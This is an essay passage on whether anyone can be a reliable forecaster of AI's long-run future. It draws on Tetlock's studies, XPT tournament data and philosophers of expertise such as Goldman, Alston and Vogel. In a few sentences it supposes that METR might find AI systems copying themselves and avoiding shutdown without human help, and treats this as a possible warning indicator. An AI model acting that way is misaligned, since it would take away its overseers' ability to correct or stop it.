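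In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to forecast which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 forecasters also judged which countries' borders would change. They gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, so he could not fully score the forecasts until 2022. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 34 people in 1997 included 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists.

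| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The proliferation specialists were clearly more accurate, mostly because they were better at discrimination. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They even beat a rule that used the true rate of proliferation for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. The border specialists' scores differed only slightly from the others', and the difference was not statistically significant.

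Nuclear proliferation and border changes are both part of international security, but specialists may not forecast them equally well. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable principles for when borders will move. If they are right, a listener should draw a forecaster's domain according to how well the causes are understood, even if that separates subjects within the same academic field.

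The study also offers some evidence that early accuracy lasts. The proliferation specialists' average Brier score worsened from 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year forecasts. Errors about borders, where specialists had no early advantage, grew about 2.5 times as fast. However, this compares two subjects, with few forecasters in each, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their forecasts were zero. AI capabilities have changed quickly, so a method that works well when most things stay the same may forecast them badly.

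The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. These are the averages:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. The two groups nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years, so even someone who fully trusts the specialists' record gains almost nothing by consulting them about those periods. The XPT has the same problem, because its more accurate forecasters also have no distinctive view of the distant future.

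Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts for different periods fitted together. If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The proliferation specialists came closest to this formula. The formula also shows that a short-run forecast of AGI may reveal little about a long-run one. If the yearly chance of AGI never changed, Nadia's 1% by 2030 would imply only about 9% by 2100. If she gives 50% by 2100, she must think the yearly chance will be nearly eight times as high, on average, after 2030 as before. Outcomes up to 2030 can help test her view of those years, but her forecast for 2100 depends mostly on the yearly chance she assumes after 2030.

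Other old forecasts add only limited evidence. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and most couldn't be compared with a simple rule. Forecasting platforms have precise questions, but *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* finds too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion from their data. For instance, people may choose easier subjects for questions about the distant future, which would make long-range forecasting look easier than it is.

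### Early predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The dates often differed by 50 years or more, and 34 of them were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the person's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the person's expected death.

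Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that the predictions of experts and non-experts looked the same, so nobody was an expert on when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this comparison rested on a mistake, and both authors agreed. They had misread a spreadsheet column about how people reached their predictions as a record of who was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups.

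Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them. The share of predictions that placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for AGI researchers, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. He warned that he had very little data, but the gap between the first two groups suggests that even "AI researchers" may be too broad a class, perhaps because optimists are more likely to work on AGI.

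The error doesn't affect the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, all of which were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala note that these looked much like the later predictions, which they take as a sign that the later ones may have the same faults. But all 15 were bound to be wrong, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can resolve. They are therefore weaker support for Nadia's 1% than they appear. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts judges predictions of human-level AI less reliable than many other kinds, though possibly still quite informative. It suspects a bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and to have their predictions published.

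Armstrong and Sotala also summarise research finding that experts tend to do better when a task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon find out whether they were right. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores meets these conditions fairly well. Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI mostly doesn't, because it can arrive only once and forecasters get no feedback before then. This is a reason to treat the two as separate domains, even without scores for forecasters' accuracy on the second. Forecasters can make the second more like the first by breaking it into steps that resolve sooner, but they then have to judge how the steps add up, and they get little practice at that.

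## What can outcomes show when they come late or never?

A track record consists of claims that people could eventually check. Goldman uses this to explain how a novice can recognise an expert without becoming one. He calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time, which is why novices can use track records. In 2000, for example, novices could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

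If someone repeatedly makes claims of this kind that turn out to be true, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. Repairs can provide the same evidence, as when a mechanic says that a certain treatment will get a car running again and the owner sees that it does. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands. Goldman adds that novices can then trust the people whom a proven expert trains or recommends, because they are probably good too.

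This route from claim to proven expert has four requirements:

- a criterion clear enough for a novice to apply
- someone who survives to apply it
- enough repetition to rule out luck
- an answer that arrives in time to use

Almost everyone who was alive in 2000 will die before the eclipse of 2130, but they could trust the prediction because astronomers had correctly predicted many earlier eclipses by the same method. Forecasts about AI in 2100 have no such track record, and they can fail all four requirements.

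### Answers that come too late

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the definition of unrecoverable collapse that the 2023 adversarial collaboration used. The world population must fall below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, before 2100 and stay there for at least a million years. This criterion is precise, but nobody could confirm a collapse that began in 2099 until about the year 1,002,099.

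Forecasts of what AI will be able to do resolve sooner, but often too late to help anyone choose between forecasters. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the XPT's forecasts of when an AI system will first meet four criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The domain experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. An arrival between 2035 and 2100 would fall inside both ranges, so it wouldn't clearly show that either group was wrong.

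The long wait may also affect the forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT's strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. However, someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would produce the same pattern. The proponents also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, and a sincere belief about when AI will become dangerous doesn't by itself explain this.

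### Disputed terms

"AGI" has no agreed meaning, so a forecast of its arrival needs a way to decide whether it has arrived. The XPT question left that judgment to Nick Bostrom. He was born in 1973, so someone else will presumably have to judge the version of the question that runs to 2100. The median probability of AGI by 2050 was 20.5% among superforecasters and 46% among the five domain experts who answered.

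In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070 under a different definition: AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. The medians were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for domain experts. Both groups thought AGI by 2070 was less likely than Bostrom announcing it by 2050. Many more people answered the later survey, which may explain part of the difference, but the definition probably matters too.

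According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that a commercially available system meets a stated definition. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. A vote guarantees an answer, but not one that is exoteric in Goldman's sense, because a layperson has to take the word of a panel that includes the people whose expertise is in question.

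Exam results are easier for a layperson to check, but they may not measure what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast because the question will be decided by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they think passing such exams doesn't even show whether AI will replace workers.

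### Warnings that work and policies nobody tries

A warning can prevent the predicted event. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing. Governments respond, the risk falls to 2%, and no catastrophe happens. Her record then includes a 20% forecast for something that didn't happen, though she may have been exactly right. Something similar may have affected the 2023 forecasts. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

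To judge such a forecaster fairly, we would need to know what would have happened without the response. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids, whose danger scientists can estimate by assuming that nobody tries to divert them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. The reader concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless, which goes too far, because a forecaster can say which precautions she is assuming. But often nobody will be able to check what would have happened under those assumptions.

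Goldman's mechanic also makes conditional claims, such as "if you do this, the car will start". The owner can test the claim by doing what the mechanic says, and can see that similar cars don't start without that step. But if a government rejects a policy, nobody can test forecasts of its effects this way, so they stay esoteric.

A forecast that depends on an event also can't be tested if the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, which implies an 87% chance that the extinction forecast will never apply.

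### What survival would show

Nobody could score a forecast after human extinction, so a forecaster who always gives extinction a 0% chance will have a perfect record whenever anyone checks it.

The XPT's median forecasts for AI were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
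| Catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here includes a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, at one point recalls 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from AI by 2100, but those are the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause.

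Suppose AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' median gave this outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the domain experts' gave it 97%. The outcome would therefore favour the lower estimate of risk by

0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.03 to 1

A listener who started out thinking that the two estimates were equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one. With several independent cases of the same kind, the ratios would multiply. The number of survivals needed to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 is

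ln 20 / ln(0.9962 / 0.97) ≈ 112

Counting each year separately doesn't provide these cases, because the yearly ratios multiply to the same 1.03. Survival until 2050 would favour the superforecasters by 1.01 to 1, and survival until 2030 by 1.0002 to 1.

Larger disagreements are easier to test. The last row of this table compares the two medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

| Forecasts for 2100 | If it doesn't happen, odds for the lower forecast | Such cases needed for 20 to 1 | If it happens, odds for the higher forecast |
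|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 0.38% or 3% | 1.03 to 1 | about 112 | 8 to 1 |
| Catastrophe, 2.13% or 12% | 1.11 to 1 | about 28 | 6 to 1 |
| Existential catastrophe, 0.12% or 20% | 1.25 to 1 | about 14 | 167 to 1 |

A disaster would be much more informative about forecasters' reliability than the absence of one. Any survivors could score the forecasts and learn whom to believe, but by then the warning would have lost most of its value.

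### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic and find that all of them fail.

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, but the result depends on which cases are considered similar, which is called the reference class problem. Car insurers can tolerate this, because their estimates might vary by only 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

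A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has directly observed the largest asteroid impacts, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Models that use the brain's computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive, such as Cotra's, rely on assumptions with much less support and don't address loss of control.

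That leaves forecasters' own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The phrasing of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Practised forecasters are probably harder to sway, but Karger says in the interview that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities.

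Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first forecaster would have a 95% chance of getting the better score only after about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

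These numbers are enormous because the two people forecast different events, and one can have better luck. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 1,000 shared questions about events with true probabilities below 1% would then be enough under either rule. An insurer could collect that many cases, so overestimates of rare events are sometimes detectable. But nobody could collect 1,000 cases of possible human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the risk that concerns them.

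Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments' use of these particular estimates, because a government that restricts AI burdens people and owes them a justification that they couldn't reasonably reject. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, and say that they largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's defence of the practice, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

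The best reply is that a government can't avoid relying on some estimate, even if nobody states it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander, a commenter on the essay, answers that people who think the risk is impossible to estimate can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander suggests that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Karger adds that debates about AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and that people can at least see from published numbers where they disagree.

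Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This view about what governments owe their citizens may be correct, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. It would lower the probability of extinction by 2100 by 0.038 percentage points according to the superforecasters' median forecast in the XPT, or by 0.3 points according to the domain experts' median. A government willing to pay for any reduction above 0.01 points should adopt the measure whichever group is right. If it would pay only for reductions above 0.1 points, it has to decide which group's forecast to use.

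The XPT's participants often agreed about priorities despite their different estimates. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. They agreed less about how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, and by the end of the tournament the superforecasters gave more of it to nuclear risk than to AI.

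### Earlier indicators

Researchers have looked for events in the next few years that should change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such proxies "elusive", and the adversarial collaboration had only modest success in finding them. Its participants proposed questions that would mostly resolve by 2030, and estimated how each possible answer would change their forecast for 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

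A small average change can include a large possible one. According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If they are consistent, their present estimate is the average of the two they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%

If METR finds nothing, the sceptics' estimate should therefore fall only from 0.1% to about 0.091%. They expect to learn almost nothing from the question, though they could learn a great deal if METR does find something.

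Most of the existing track record concerns AI capabilities, but neither progress in many capabilities nor AI's near-term effects on the economy seemed to be a strong indicator for either group. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, while those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. An answer that would persuade one group might therefore not persuade the other.

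The two sides also agreed about much of the future and disagreed mainly about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, a category that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Even the earlier date is 15 years after most of the questions resolve.

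Better indicators may still exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and developed 75 questions from the interviews. The questions that resolve by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative about extinction from AI as popular questions on forecasting platforms. The popular questions may be a very low baseline, though, since people didn't write them to help forecast extinction.

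A good indicator can distinguish between forecasters much sooner than waiting to see whether humanity survives. If one group gives a dangerous finding by METR a 30% chance and another gives it 1%, a positive result favours the first group by 30 to 1. But the result only tests how well they forecast METR's findings, not how well they judge how much such a finding should raise the probability of extinction. Two people could both accept that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and still disagree as much as before about whether humans would lose control of it.

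## Can someone be reliable without anyone knowing it?

Nobody can yet point to outcomes that show whose judgment about losing control of AI is better. It is tempting to infer that nobody's judgment is any good, but a person can be reliable without being able to prove it. Disputes about forecasters of AI often confuse three claims:

- Nobody is reliable about the long-run future of AI.
- Somebody is reliable about it, but nobody can tell who.
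- Somebody is reliable about it, and some people have good reason to think so.

If the last claim is true, at least one forecaster is knowably reliable, which means that the forecaster is reliable and someone has, or could get, good reason to believe it. The usual arguments about AI forecasts support different claims, and some support less than they seem to.

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
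| Forecasters get no feedback on questions about 2100, and the answers depend on many intermediate events | Nobody is reliable |
| One survey's median dates for two similar descriptions of full automation were 69 years apart | The surveyed researchers are unreliable on this question, though someone else may not be |
| One group puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and another at 20% | At most one group is about right |
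| Human survival until 2100 would do little to favour a low estimate over a high one | Nobody can tell from survival who is reliable |
| Laypeople cannot check the technical premises | Laypeople cannot tell who is reliable, though specialists might |
| Some people forecast AI well over a few years, and the same skill works over decades | Somebody is knowably reliable |

The last argument would be the most useful to a listener, but nobody has tested its second half. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to estimates of existential risk is that no forecaster can justify one to a sceptic. This mostly supports the claim that nobody can tell who is reliable, because a forecaster who can't justify an estimate this way could still have a sound way of judging such risks. To show that nobody is reliable, a critic would have to show that nothing people can observe today indicates how AI will turn out,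 which is itself a bold claim about the future.

Published estimates cover almost the whole range, so somebody's estimate may well be close to the truth. That doesn't show that anybody is an expert, because the estimate could be close by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right.

Specialists can judge a colleague's reliability by checking the colleague's claims against their own opinions about the subject. Kitcher calls this method calibration, and Goldman says novices can't use it. Calibration works well in a field where people agree on most things, but in a dispute about AI risk it would lead each side to rate its own members as more reliable than its opponents.

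### Being justified and knowing that one is

Some people object to truth-based definitions of expertise because we may not learn who was an expert until decades or centuries after the person's death. Goldman grants that this problem may be common, but he denies that it counts against the definition, since it shows only that some facts are hard to discover. By this standard, a forecaster with a reliable way of judging AI risk is an expert now, even if historians don't find out until 2150.

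This answer is externalist because it lets a person's standing depend on facts they may be unable to check. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston defends the possibility of such cases by distinguishing being justified in believing something from being justified in believing that one is justified. He thinks philosophers often confuse the two. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain, but it has no concept of evidence. Someone may also learn the local news from a reliable newspaper without ever asking whether it is reliable.

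Alston uses food to make the same point against sceptics. Whether a meal nourishes someone depends on what it is made of, not on what they know about it, so a person who can't prove that their dinner isn't cardboard may still be well fed. Similarly, a forecaster who can't rule out that her method is worthless may still have a good method.

However, Alston says that if you report what you see, I am justified in believing you only if I am justified in supposing that your own belief is justified. The externalist answer therefore allows for an unrecognised expert on AI, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe her.

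Goldman reports that Tyler Burge and Richard Foley think a person's saying something gives others some reason to accept it, even if they know nothing about the speaker. But he points out that this doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because a listener can't be entitled to believe both. Even a trusting listener who hears estimates of 0.12% and 20% needs some further reason to prefer one.

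### The clairvoyant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best-known objection to externalism, Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence for or against the idea that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or sensation. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is unjustified, although a reliable process produced it.

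Reliabilists have several replies. Jack Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. He thinks readers assume that Norman's power appeared suddenly, perhaps after an accident with radioactive waste. Goldman once suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses its justification because of a defeater, a consideration that undermines it. On his early account, a belief has a defeater if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led them to give the belief up. Critics have found counterexamples to this account, but it fits many ordinary cases.

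The objection threatens reliabilism about justification more than it threatens a truth-based definition of experts. Someone could hold that Norman is an expert on where the President is, even though his beliefs about it aren't justified. Grundmann's evidence-linked definition would exclude Norman, because he has no evidence about the President's movements.

Suppose a forecaster, Petra, has strong and reliable hunches about when AI will reach distant milestones. She is worse off than Norman in two ways. He has no evidence against his power, but Petra can easily learn that many people have felt just as sure about dates for human-level AI and been wrong, which gives her a reason to doubt her hunches. Norman could also check his answers in a newspaper every day, and after a hundred correct ones he would have excellent reason to trust himself, but Petra can't check a hunch about 2080 for more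 than fifty years.

### Checking a source against itself

A forecaster who has no outcomes may look for reassurance in a model. To see how this can go wrong, consider Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, although she has no reason to think that it works. In fact it works perfectly. She reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
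3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. The same has happened on many other occasions, so the gauge is reliable.

Each step uses a reliable process, so simple reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne is justified in her conclusion. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have reached the same conclusion if it were broken.

Stewart Cohen noticed that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. Theories that forbid this would require people to establish that their eyes are reliable before believing anything they saw, and James Van Cleve argues that such theories lead to widespread scepticism. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) is mostly optimistic that people can justify claims that a source is reliable despite this kind of circularity.

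So it would help to know what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning in particular. One proposal is that she carries out a "No Lose Investigation", which could never count against the hypothesis it tests. Jonathan Weisberg proposes that her reasoning involves feedback. Her beliefs about the tank make it more probable that the gauge is reliable than the readings alone do, even though she got all those beliefs from the readings.

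Suppose Tomas builds a model of AI progress and adopts its dates for ten milestones as his own forecasts. He then cites the perfect agreement between his forecasts and the model as evidence that the model is accurate. He is making Roxanne's mistake, and few people would be fooled by it.

In a subtler version, Tomas has a hunch that AI will automate research in about 2031. His model first gives 2055, so he looks for a faulty assumption, finds one and corrects it. When the model gives 2032, he stops looking. Every correction may be reasonable, but he would have kept making them until the model gave a date close to his, whether or not 2031 was right. The model's result therefore adds no support for his hunch, even though he now seems to have two sources for the date.

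To get real support, Tomas would need a check that could go against him. He could fix the assumptions before seeing what date they imply, or test the model on data he didn't use to build it. Without such a check, the model might still be excellent, as Roxanne's gauge is, but neither he nor his readers would have reason to think so.

### What a listener needs

The philosopher John Hardwig argues that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a listener needs only some other reason to think that the expert's reasons are good. If a stranger in the street states a theorem, you have more reason to believe it if you recognise the stranger as a mathematics professor than if you see a nine-year-old child. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe the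 descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

A listener who wants to defer to a forecaster about AI in 2100 therefore needs reason to think the forecaster is reliable on that kind of question. If another forecaster disagrees, the listener also needs reason to think the first is better. Grundmann adds that the particular judgment must come from the person's expertise, since even a real expert's opinion may come from bias or self-interest. The listener doesn't need proof of any of this. Weak evidence can justify leaning towards one forecaster, though not deferring fully.

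### Arguments, credentials and reputation

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate even if they can't assess the arguments. If one speaker has an answer to every objection and the other often has none, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs, because good coaching can produce both.

Grundmann doubts that performance in debate has any substantial weight, and gives the example of a 2019 German television talk show on which two professors disagreed about whether low levels of nitrogen oxides from traffic harm health. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick-witted and appealed to common sense. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and many studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But a quick search would have shown that he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, while his opponent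 was studying their effects and had the overwhelming majority of experts on his side.

In debates about AI risk, well-informed speakers on both sides have usually prepared replies to the other's arguments. A listener to the 2023 adversarial collaboration would probably not have found one side regularly unable to answer. Arguments are more useful for finding weak forecasters than reliable ones. Anyone can spot the mistake if a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and a 5% chance of the same catastrophe by 2060. But a forecaster can avoid such mistakes and still be far from the truth.

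Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. An institution awards a degree when it believes the student has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. How well the degree indicates expertise therefore depends on how good those methods and facts are. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have many credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers think its holder can do research in the field. Neither it nor any other established qualification certifies an ability to forecast what AI will do to society in 2100.

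Studies of expert opinion on AI risk have to choose their experts by signs of this kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people in late 2025 who had either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Participants decided for themselves which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took further precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were specialists in AI risk and not forecasters with a record of accuracy. The entry requirements are good evidence that participants had worked on the subject, but they don't show that the 21.5% estimate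 is accurate.

Reputation mostly reflects past achievements. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. He also notes that controversial papers attract many citations, and that reviewers may accept a paper because it is important and well argued, without agreeing with it. Geoffrey Hinton had an outstanding reputation in AI research when he wrongly predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete. His reputation was good evidence that he understood neural networks, but the prediction also required knowledge of hospitals.

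### Interests and bias

Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Part of the gap could arise because companies sponsor research on drugs they already expect to do well, but the gap is still a good reason for caution.

Listeners aren't always this cautious. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) finds that conflicts of interest affected students' belief in scientific claims but had little effect on people in its other samples.

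With AI, it is hard to find anyone without an interest. Company executives benefit when investors expect powerful AI soon. Organisations that work on AI safety can raise more money when donors fear a catastrophe, and prominent sceptics have reputations to protect. Interests may also result from beliefs. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a good reason to take a job trying to prevent that, so having the job doesn't show that the salary produced the belief.

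Goldman thinks a bias is harder for novices to detect when it affects a whole field, because the people who could confirm or correct an opinion share the bias. Selection can produce such a bias even if everyone is sincere. Some participants in Saeri and colleagues' study nominated themselves, and the researchers warn that these people may be more worried about AI than other experts.

Grundmann treats bias as a negative sign only, since plenty of impartial people know nothing about AI.

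### When agreement adds evidence

If many forecasters agree, it seems natural to believe them. Goldman shows with a calculation that their number may count for nothing. Suppose Xavier accepts a claim about AI, and then Yasmin accepts it too. The strength of their combined support is

[P(Xavier accepts it, if true) / P(Xavier accepts it, if false)] × [P(Yasmin accepts it, if Xavier does and it is true) / P(Yasmin accepts it, if Xavier does and it is false)]

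Say that Xavier accepts 60% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. His opinion alone favours the claim by 3 to 1, which would raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 75%. What Yasmin adds depends on how she responds to claims that he has already accepted:

| Yasmin | Accepts if true | Accepts if false | Combined odds | Listener's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judges independently, as well as Xavier does | 60% | 20% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
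| is influenced by him but catches some of his mistakes | 80% | 60% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| always follows him | 100% | 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| follows him 40% of the time, whether he is right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

In the last two rows, the second part of the formula equals 1, so Yasmin's opinion adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". She may be exactly as reliable as Xavier, and must be if she always believes what he does, but her opinion is still useless to someone who already knows his. Tomas's adjusted model is also a reflector, because it would have ended up agreeing with him whether he was right or wrong.

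A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose each independent opinion is worth odds of 3 to 1, and a leader and 100 devoted followers accept a claim that three independent people reject. The leader and followers count as one opinion, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour, while the other three give 27 to 1 against, so the claim is probably false.

Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence for a claim. She may have reached her opinion separately, for example through a different experiment. Or she may have heard the first person's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that those objections failed. In both cases, she might have rejected the claim if it were false.

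Many forecasters of AI rely on the same few sources, though they rarely follow one leader. Two people who have never heard of each other may both extend METR's graph of task lengths, and if the graph is misleading, it will mislead them both. Goldman thinks such shared influences are extremely common among people in the same field, so novices shouldn't assume that experts form their views independently.

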